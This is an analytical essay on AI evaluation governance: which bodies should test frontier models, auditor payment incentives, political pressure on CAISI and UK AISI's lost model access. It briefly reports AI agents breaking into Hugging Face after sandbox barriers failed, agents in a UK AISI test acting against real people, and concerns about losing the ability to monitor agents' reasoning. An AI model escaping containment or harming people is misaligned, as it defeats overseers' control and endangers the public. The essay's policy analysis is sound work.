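Governments tend to do more where the ratings are higher. An accident at a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, and there are few operators to inspect, so the regulator itself judges the evidence, which it collects alongside the company's staff. Radio devices are far less dangerous and too numerous for officials to test individually, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

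Nine cases can only suggest a rule, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who does the audits without measuring how well they turn out. Some of their ratings are also crude, such as the one for public attention, which they based on the number of Google News results. In the appendix, they rate information about radio devices as highly sensitive because of export controls, but in the main text they attribute the government's small role partly to the information being less sensitive. Aviation ranks second in their table, yet the American regulator had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

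### The three steps

The rule starts with criticality. When the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or a proper check is expensive, the auditor's independence matters more than speed and cost, so the work should go to a public body or to a private specialist that a public body appoints. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

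Officials next consider who can do the audits efficiently. This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, who could acquire them, and how many audits there will be. An agency may be able to inspect six companies but not thousands of products, so a large volume of routine audits should go to private firms, as long as the auditors don't need sensitive information.

Officials then match the job to a type of auditor. A public body can have security clearances and legal powers, but it can't expand quickly. A firm appointed by the government brings specialists and has a reason to do careful work, because the government decides whether to reappoint it. A firm chosen by the developer can adapt faster but has a reason to be lenient. The developer's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

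Stein and colleagues conclude that, for advanced AI, public bodies should take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Officials might work in one team with appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private auditors would carry out governance audits, which examine a company's management and procedures, as well as most security audits and black-box tests, such as standard sets of questions. The government would supervise this market by accrediting auditors and setting quality standards, with consequences for auditors that fall short.

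This conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI an average rating between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could rank below the power grid or above nuclear plants. Since they wrote in 2024, two models have beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range and hundreds of agents have broken into Hugging Face, which makes a rating near 2.86 easier to defend.

### Three tasks under the rule

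A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is critical on every count. Most victims would be outsiders, and nobody knows how much a model would help an attacker. A thorough test requires scarce experts and a version of the model without safeguards, and some of the knowledge involved is secret. Few companies build frontier models, so an institute could probably keep up with them, and efficiency is not a reason to give the test to private auditors. The institute should therefore run the test itself or appoint a specialist with a clearance. A private firm could still ask the model ordinary biology questions as a cheap early check.

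It is harder to decide who should audit the protection of a model's weights. The auditors would try to break into the company's network, inspect its buildings and review who can copy the files. Many security firms know how to do this, which is a reason to use a private auditor. But a report on how to steal a frontier model would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Stein and colleagues make an exception for security audits that involve information this harmful, and this audit probably qualifies.

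The cited cases don't settle the matter, since the government leaves most of the cybersecurity auditing to others for the power grid but not for nuclear plants. The government could sensibly compromise by appointing a private firm whose staff have security clearances and having its own agencies test the defences against foreign states.

Checking that a company follows its own safety policy is the easiest of the three tasks to leave to private auditors. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and compares what the company did with what it promised. Auditors do similar work in many industries, and most of the records wouldn't endanger the public if they leaked. The company could hire an assurance firm, provided that a public body had accredited the firm and could penalise poor work. The Illinois audit is close to this arrangement, except that nobody approves the auditor in advance.

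This check may still depend on the biological test. If the policy requires the company to delay any model that gives serious help with weapons, the auditor has to know whether the model gives such help, and the institute may have classified the test result.

### Who should write the tests?

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, apply similar reasoning to the writing of tests. Their report comes from Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Stein contributed to it. Whoever writes a test decides what it will count as dangerous, so a company could write one that its own model would pass. But much of the necessary expertise is inside those companies. The report compares four arrangements:

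- An institute writes the test itself. This protects secrets and independence, but it is expensive and doesn't help private evaluators develop.
- An institute writes the test with contracted experts. It gains their knowledge and can still use classified information, though coordination takes time and money.
- An institute, a foundation or an AI company pays an outside group to write the test. Several groups can experiment and repeat each other's work, but officials have less control over quality.
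- An AI company writes the test, voluntarily or because the law requires it. This is cheap and draws on the most expertise, but the company has a conflict of interest.

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, but the list has eight. Four concern the danger: what expertise is needed to understand it, whether the work involves secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the people writing the test have enough incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily officials could verify that the test works.

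Officials first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, access, clearance or money to write the test. Then they look for whoever can produce a good test fastest and is independent enough for the danger in question. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should ask whether they would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

As a result, two tests for the same danger can go to different evaluators. In one of the report's examples, evaluators with nearly full access to a model's workings test whether it gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Writing this test could require classified information, so an institute should do it. Another example is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people who rely on unclassified knowledge. This requires biologists but probably no classified information, and Thurnherr and colleagues would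 pay several outside groups to design such studies. They might also require AI companies to develop some tests of this kind that officials could verify. They warn against overestimating how much work on biological risks requires a security clearance, which suggests that an institute could give more of it to others than the danger alone would imply.

Many tests work on any model, so one organization can write them and another can run them. Others have to be adapted to each model by trial and error, which makes it hard to separate writing the test from running it.

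Thurnherr and colleagues also want public bodies to help outside evaluators get started. An institute could negotiate access to models for them, so that they depended less on developers' goodwill. It could also take on some of the evaluators' legal liability for a few years. Having more evaluators would be a safeguard if a government cut its institute's budget.

### Help that institutes already give

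UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for building and running tests of AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. A new firm that uses Inspect doesn't have to build its own tools. Shared software should also make it easier for testers to repeat each other's work, which was a problem in the international network's first joint exercise. But a fault in Inspect could distort many organisations' results at once.

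In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the questions are ambiguous on purpose, since a process for making a useful material may also make a harmful one. CAISI chose the subject, experts compiled the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The two organisations worked under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The partnership is an example of the joint development that Thurnherr and colleagues describe.

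Scale tried DualChem on about 30 frontier models. It reports that they generally answered about half the questions correctly, and that the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results suggest a weakness in the models' safeguards, but it would take an uplift study to show how much a beginner could achieve with the answers.

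Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. In Stein and colleagues' terms, a private company helps with the first two stages and officials do the judging. The public can't check that judgement, though, because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

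The UK government's broader plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), covers the whole market for AI assurance, meaning services that measure and report whether AI systems are trustworthy. It counts more than 524 companies, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI come down. Some of this work has little to do with frontier developers. In October 2026, for instance, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a service that tests chatbots and summarisation tools for the businesses that use them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

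Customers can't easily tell whether an assurance firm is any good. The roadmap discusses certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting whole firms. It favours starting with individuals, because too few technical standards exist yet for judging methods or firms. In Britain, accreditation is the job of UKAS, the national accreditation body, not UK AISI. UKAS is already developing accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

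Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, and gave it one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a guide to the information that auditors need from clients. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) among the founding members, but not UK AISI. All three were still under way in September, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

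The roadmap had also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, open to applicants from spring 2026. In the autumn, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". NPL is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, puts the government's investment in the centre at £10.5 million. It is unclear whether this money comes out of the fund. If it does, about £0.5 million will be left for everyone else.

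### A bigger role for UK AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that UK AISI should become the centre of this market. They think the institute relies too heavily on early access to models, which American officials had recently interrupted for 17 days. Under their proposal, it would develop Inspect into a shared standard and help public bodies buy assurance services. Some critical infrastructure may need British firms to check its AI systems, so UK AISI would help set the requirements and UKAS would certify the firms that met them.

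The plan for public contracts is the most promising part, because an auditor with government customers can better afford to lose a developer's business. But UK AISI's remit is the security risks of advanced AI, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen it. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff. That danger is real, because engineers who help a water company write a contract have less time to test frontier models.

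They believe no other public body is better placed to do this. NPL may be better placed, at least for ordinary business products, because it specialises in measurement and already has its new centre. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes NPL and UK AISI as jointly anchoring the roadmap's work on innovation and measurement. UK AISI could limit its own work to frontier models and their use in critical infrastructure.

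### Risks that fall between two auditors

The Hugging Face attack shows how evaluators can miss a danger when they divide the work. OpenAI's agents were skilled at hacking, many of their tasks had no solution, and the barriers meant to isolate them failed. Under the rule, an institute might have tested the agents' abilities, a security firm the barriers, and an assurance firm the company's procedures for approving tests. All three could have done competent work without anyone asking what would happen if capable agents were given impossible tasks behind weak barriers.

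Stein and colleagues want the public body to see private auditors' evidence and review their work, which would give it a chance to notice such combinations. The institute would also have to share information with the auditors, who can't tell whether a developer kept its promise to delay a dangerous model unless they know the model is dangerous. Either at least one person on the auditor's team would need a security clearance, or the institute would have to tell the auditor yes or no on whether the model is dangerous.

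Somebody also has to be responsible for the overall conclusion. Where there is a regulator, it is the obvious choice because it can order repairs as well as read the reports. In Britain, the regulator that the Commons committee proposed could do this. Without a regulator, each auditor could truthfully say that a missed danger was outside its assignment.

### Accrediting a rival

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund outside evaluators, accredit them and negotiate their access to models. An institute that did all three would be judging firms that it had funded and that compete with it for engineers and for time with new models. It might be reluctant to admit that it had funded a poor evaluator. Even if it meant to be fair, it might treat its own methods as the only good ones and mark down a firm for not using Inspect.

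Britain avoids much of this by leaving accreditation to UKAS, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri would keep it there. UKAS would still need advice from people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for UK AISI or for firms that might seek accreditation. The consortium has a similar problem, because BSI is helping to write the skills framework and also sells AI assessments.

The institutes need outside checks as well. After agents in one of UK AISI's tests acted against real people in July 2026, the institute planned an independent review by METR. If UK AISI also decided whether METR was fit to audit developers, each would have a reason to judge the other leniently.

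### If private auditors gain deep access

In 2024 few outside evaluators could examine more than a model's answers. By the autumn of 2026 METR had read the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators. At the two highest AI Assurance Levels, private auditors would have white-box access to every model. If such access becomes normal, the institutes will lose one of their practical advantages over private firms.

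The argument from criticality would still hold, because a developer can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily, and even a private auditor who can inspect every weight may lack classified knowledge and depend on the developer's fees. A government-appointed firm with cleared staff and a legal right of access would avoid these problems, and the rule already allows for such a firm. Deep private access is therefore a good reason for governments to appoint more private specialists, but not for letting developers choose who tests for the worst dangers.

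It would be better to divide the work by how much harm outsiders could suffer and how secret the necessary knowledge is than by level of access, which is only a rough guide to who should do a test. DualChem, for example, needs only black-box access, but it deals with dangerous chemistry and its questions have to stay secret. A white-box study of why a model invents legal citations would need the weights but no state secrets.

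Any division of the work will probably change over time. According to Stein and colleagues, regulators in aviation and medical devices learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards and gradually let private auditors do more. AI institutes could do the same as their methods mature. But they would have to keep running some difficult tests themselves, even if a private firm could run them for less, because officials who stop testing models will eventually lose the ability to judge whether others are testing them well.

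## Who pays the auditor, and who can press for a softer finding

Everyone in this debate wants examiners who will report bad news, but they disagree about whether private auditors or government testers are more likely to do so. A private auditor can lose a client over a harsh finding, and a government tester answers to politicians, who can press for a softer one.

An auditor can soften a finding without lying. Suppose 3 of 200 serious attacks get past a model's biological safeguards. One auditor writes that the safeguards failed and explains how. Another writes that they stopped more than 98% of attacks and recommends further work. Both reports are accurate, but a company would find it much easier to launch the model after the second.

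### The auditee-pays problem

In most industries with private auditors, a company chooses its own auditor, pays it and receives its report. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to soften its findings, and a reputation for leniency can attract other clients. The Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire another auditor next year.

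A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the grade. Regulators in many countries rely on these grades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of problems with these ratings. One compared the ratings that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

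The other study compared two teams at a single agency before the financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency had better information than it gave its customers. Neither study was an experiment, though, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

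### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to be audited every year. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could work for a plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

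Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

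- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

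Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks on plants in the old system. In that system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

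About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some re-checks. The researchers also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

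### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one plant and a threat of decertification. These safeguards didn't prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid the auditors. California is building similar safeguards for AI auditors, and Gujarat's experience is a good reason to doubt that accreditation alone would protect the public from lenient ones.

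Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job at hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and evaluators specialise, so a lottery might assign cybersecurity specialists to a biology test. An official could choose at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular test, but sometimes there would be only one or two.

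Re-checks like these would only partly work for AI audits. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. A second evaluator could also repeat a test of an AI model, provided that the developer kept the same version available. But two honest evaluators might disagree because of small differences in method, and there is no measurement to repeat when an auditor judges whether a company's board took a warning seriously. It would be difficult to pay auditors for accuracy on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

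Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close a plant, and Duflo and colleagues think this is why the plants responded to better audits. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. More honest audits might therefore improve the reports without making the models safer. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### What to reward auditors for

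A government that wants better audits also has to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* studies this with a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The government requires each company to use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditors have higher costs and, in the main version, catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while bad auditors never catch one.

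The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safe to be. Over time, auditors and companies copy their more successful competitors.

In the model, paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails to sustain good auditing. If a bad auditor makes a profit of 0 and a good one a loss of 1 before any bounty, the bounty doesn't close the gap. Companies behave safely when they see that an auditor is good, so the good auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and still loses 1. Auditors learn to stop investing in good work, and companies then go back to cutting corners.

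The model's alternative is to pay every auditor a sum *g* for each company it examines, and take the money back if the government later finds unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. If companies behave safely only under good auditors, a good auditor ends up with *g* − 1 and a bad one with 0. Good auditing is then more profitable whenever *g* is greater than 1, the extra cost of doing it well. With *g* set at 1.2, many, but not all, auditors become good, and companies behave more safely. Mixing in bounties can undo this, even if they make up only 20% of the reward.

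In Gujarat, auditors' second-year pay was fairly similar, since all of them received a fee but those whose readings didn't match the re-checks received less. The scheme's serious weakness for AI is that the government must discover what the auditor missed, and many governments lack the experts to do that. The model also leaves out collusion between auditors and companies. Auditing does less good with 10 companies than with 50, and the number at the frontier is closer to 10.

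*Both eyes open* also compares private auditors with a government regulator that catches just as many unsafe companies and always does good work. The regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down when the risks are low, so the paper concludes that private auditors are preferable when nobody knows how dangerous AI is. That advantage matters much less if AI could do great harm to outsiders, because in the model overregulation then does little harm by comparison. The comparison also assumes that nobody in government tells the regulator to be lenient.

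### Who pays AI's evaluators now

Some evaluators avoid the problem of auditees paying their auditors by refusing developers' money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it relies on donors instead. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying the firm directly because it considers the work urgent. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic accepts that this arrangement isn't ideal and thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It was also discussing trials of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would pay their own costs.

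Other business between an evaluator and a developer is a concern, as well as the fee. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron in consulting fees while also auditing its accounts, is a good precedent for their worry. Faculty could do honest work anyway, but a harsh report might cost its parent company, Accenture, much more than the evaluation fee.

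METR refuses fees, but critics point to its staff's ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI disasters. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

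Ties to a developer might make an evaluator too gentle, and ties to effective altruism might make it too alarmed, but critics have not shown that either kind distorted METR's findings. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer to give it access, and METR admits that its worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the developer's employees to speak freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

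Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

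Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies leaking any. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and did so more than once. It told NPR that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

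OpenAI's public statements don't describe the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. But the uncertainty makes audits harder, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an auditor. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

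The three wrote to OpenAI's leaders asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, and on 9 October said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi, who sides with the three, considers those rules an early test of the company's sincerity. They would be more informative than another statement of support, because an auditor could check whether staff were able to use them.

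### Political pressure on CAISI

A government tester doesn't have to keep a client, but CAISI's independence suffered in 2026. In April the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI hasn't had a permanent director since. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. By August members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped.

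Some critics worry about the request that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. They fear that the White House could change or play down findings to please the industry. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but the halt in publishing makes this much harder to check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

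Others argue that being closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. They may be right. CAISI can't order a company to do anything, so a call from the White House may be the best way to get a dangerous flaw fixed. But this would help only when the White House wanted to act. If officials preferred not to embarrass an American company before an important launch, CAISI's closeness to them would make it easier for them to suppress a warning.

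A developer's influence over its auditor is constant, but it usually affects only one company's reports. The US government, by contrast, may leave CAISI alone for years and then block all its reports with one instruction, and British ministers have similar power over UK AISI. Working with a foreign institute gives some protection, as CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI in July showed.

The evidence against having auditees pay their auditors is stronger than the evidence from CAISI, because it includes a randomised experiment, while CAISI is a single case. When a developer freely chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody repeats the work, the conditions are much like those under which auditing failed in Gujarat. A public institute avoids that problem but still needs protection from pressure to soften its findings.

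### What each remedy would remove

Most proposed remedies deal with only some of these pressures.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer's power to withhold an auditor's fee | The developer's control over access; contributors' power to stop paying |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one | The developer's control over access; possible favouritism by whoever assigns the work |
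| Federal clearinghouse | The developer's power over both fees and choice | Developers' freedom to stay out, if joining is optional; political pressure on the clearinghouse |
| Cooling-off period | Loyalty to a recent employer, or the hope of an early job offer | The influence of fees and access |
| Statutory duty to publish | A company's or government's power to bury a whole report | Soft wording and excessive redactions |

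None of the five verifies whether a finding is correct. The repeated readings did that in Gujarat, and the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do it for AI.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe how a pooled fund could work. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. Even the smaller amount would probably pay for several audits at the second AI Assurance Level. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial money.

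In Gujarat, however, the researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the audited companies financed it and could leave. A large contributor might threaten to withdraw unless the fund chose friendlier assessors. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law.

Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. After the dismissals at OpenAI, protecting employees who answer an assessor's questions would also make sense.

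The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single federal body that would accredit auditors, fund their work through industry fees and assign them to developers. This is closer to the Gujarat package than a pooled fund alone would be. But the fees would be opt-in, so the least cooperative developers could presumably stay out.

The federation supports private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. That is also an argument against its own clearinghouse, since a White House that could silence CAISI might also try to influence which auditors got accredited. Such interference would at least do less harm, because the clearinghouse wouldn't write the reports. Congress could also limit interference by requiring the clearinghouse to assign audits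 by lottery among qualified firms.

Licensing auditors is a milder remedy. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would give a role to independent verification organisations. Fathom, the policy non-profit that helped draft the bill, developed a model in which the government would license these organisations to test whether AI companies met safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence alone may not prevent it, since Gujarat's auditors also had government certificates. A licence would help more if officials repeated some of the audits and the developer didn't choose the auditor.

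Cooling-off periods limit how soon people can move between a company and the body that audits it. California's 12-month rule for registered auditors covers people who come from the audited company. A similar rule for the years after an audit could stop assessors from going straight to work for a company they had examined. But strict rules would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. Conflicts from owning shares are easier to handle, because an assessor who still owns part of Anthropic could examine another developer instead.

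Rotating auditors regularly would also loosen their ties to clients, and Koivula and Tlaie recommend it. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reporting. Such reforms are also hard to pass. After Enron collapsed, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but it didn't become law. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

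Of the five remedies, only a duty to publish would have directly addressed CAISI's silence. American car-safety officials already crash-test vehicles and publish the data. A law could require an AI institute to publish, within a fixed time, the name of each model it tested, what it looked for and what it concluded. The institute could leave out details that would help an attacker. An instruction like the one in June would then be illegal unless Congress changed the law.

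Illinois already requires private audits to be published. METR's agreement with OpenAI let METR state publicly if the company had removed something important. If the law gave auditors the same right, they could help prevent misleading redactions.

A duty to publish could also reduce testing. A president could tell the institute to examine fewer models, and developers might withdraw from voluntary agreements if every bad result became public. A law that required publication would therefore need to require the tests too and give the institute a right of access to the models.

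## Access, staff and money: who is able to audit

Even an auditor that nobody can pressure needs access to the model and enough skilled staff to examine it. UK AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg article in Business Standard. In September 2026 it still couldn't test Anthropic's newest Mythos model. Private auditors sometimes see more than the institutes do, but only on terms the developer has agreed to.

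### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of companies instead of the public. UK AISI published its cyber tests of the model within six days, as Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, and two days later the UK government warned business leaders about the risks in an open letter. But in May, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos, though OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its own latest model.

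In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for all its customers, according to Security.NL's *Kamervragen over wereldwijd uitschakelen van AI-modellen Fable en Mythos*. The interruption was fairly short, since by 25 July UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in the tests that led to its own security incident.

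Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. Later in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

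On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The news was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

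On 12 October, AI minister Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) states that this followed work with developers and the US government.

### What is confirmed

On-the-record statements from Anthropic, de Zoete and Narayan show that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September and was testing other new models by mid-October.

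Reports of the White House's request rely on unnamed sources. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The story is quite credible because officials from both countries supported it, but OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House confirmed it.

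It is also unproven that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Anthropic's announcement shows that the US government had some say in who got the model. But British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make the companies at least partly responsible.

British ministers have never confirmed that UK AISI lost access to more than this one model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that he had been working to "retain" access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want a bigger role for UK AISI, write that American officials interrupted its access for 17 days. That matches the time between 25 September, when the British official confirmed the request, and Narayan's announcement. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nearly six weeks.

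Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example doesn't show that the Americans had dropped their request. Better evidence came in November, when UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before its release, though possibly only after the US government had finished its own tests.

The order in which governments test a model matters because there is little time before launch, and UK AISI's deeper tests take several weeks. If American officials test a model for most of the month before its launch, UK AISI may get only a few days with it, or get it at the same time as the public. British officials could still warn hospitals and banks, but they would be much less likely to persuade the developer to change the model.

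### Whether a legal right of access would have helped

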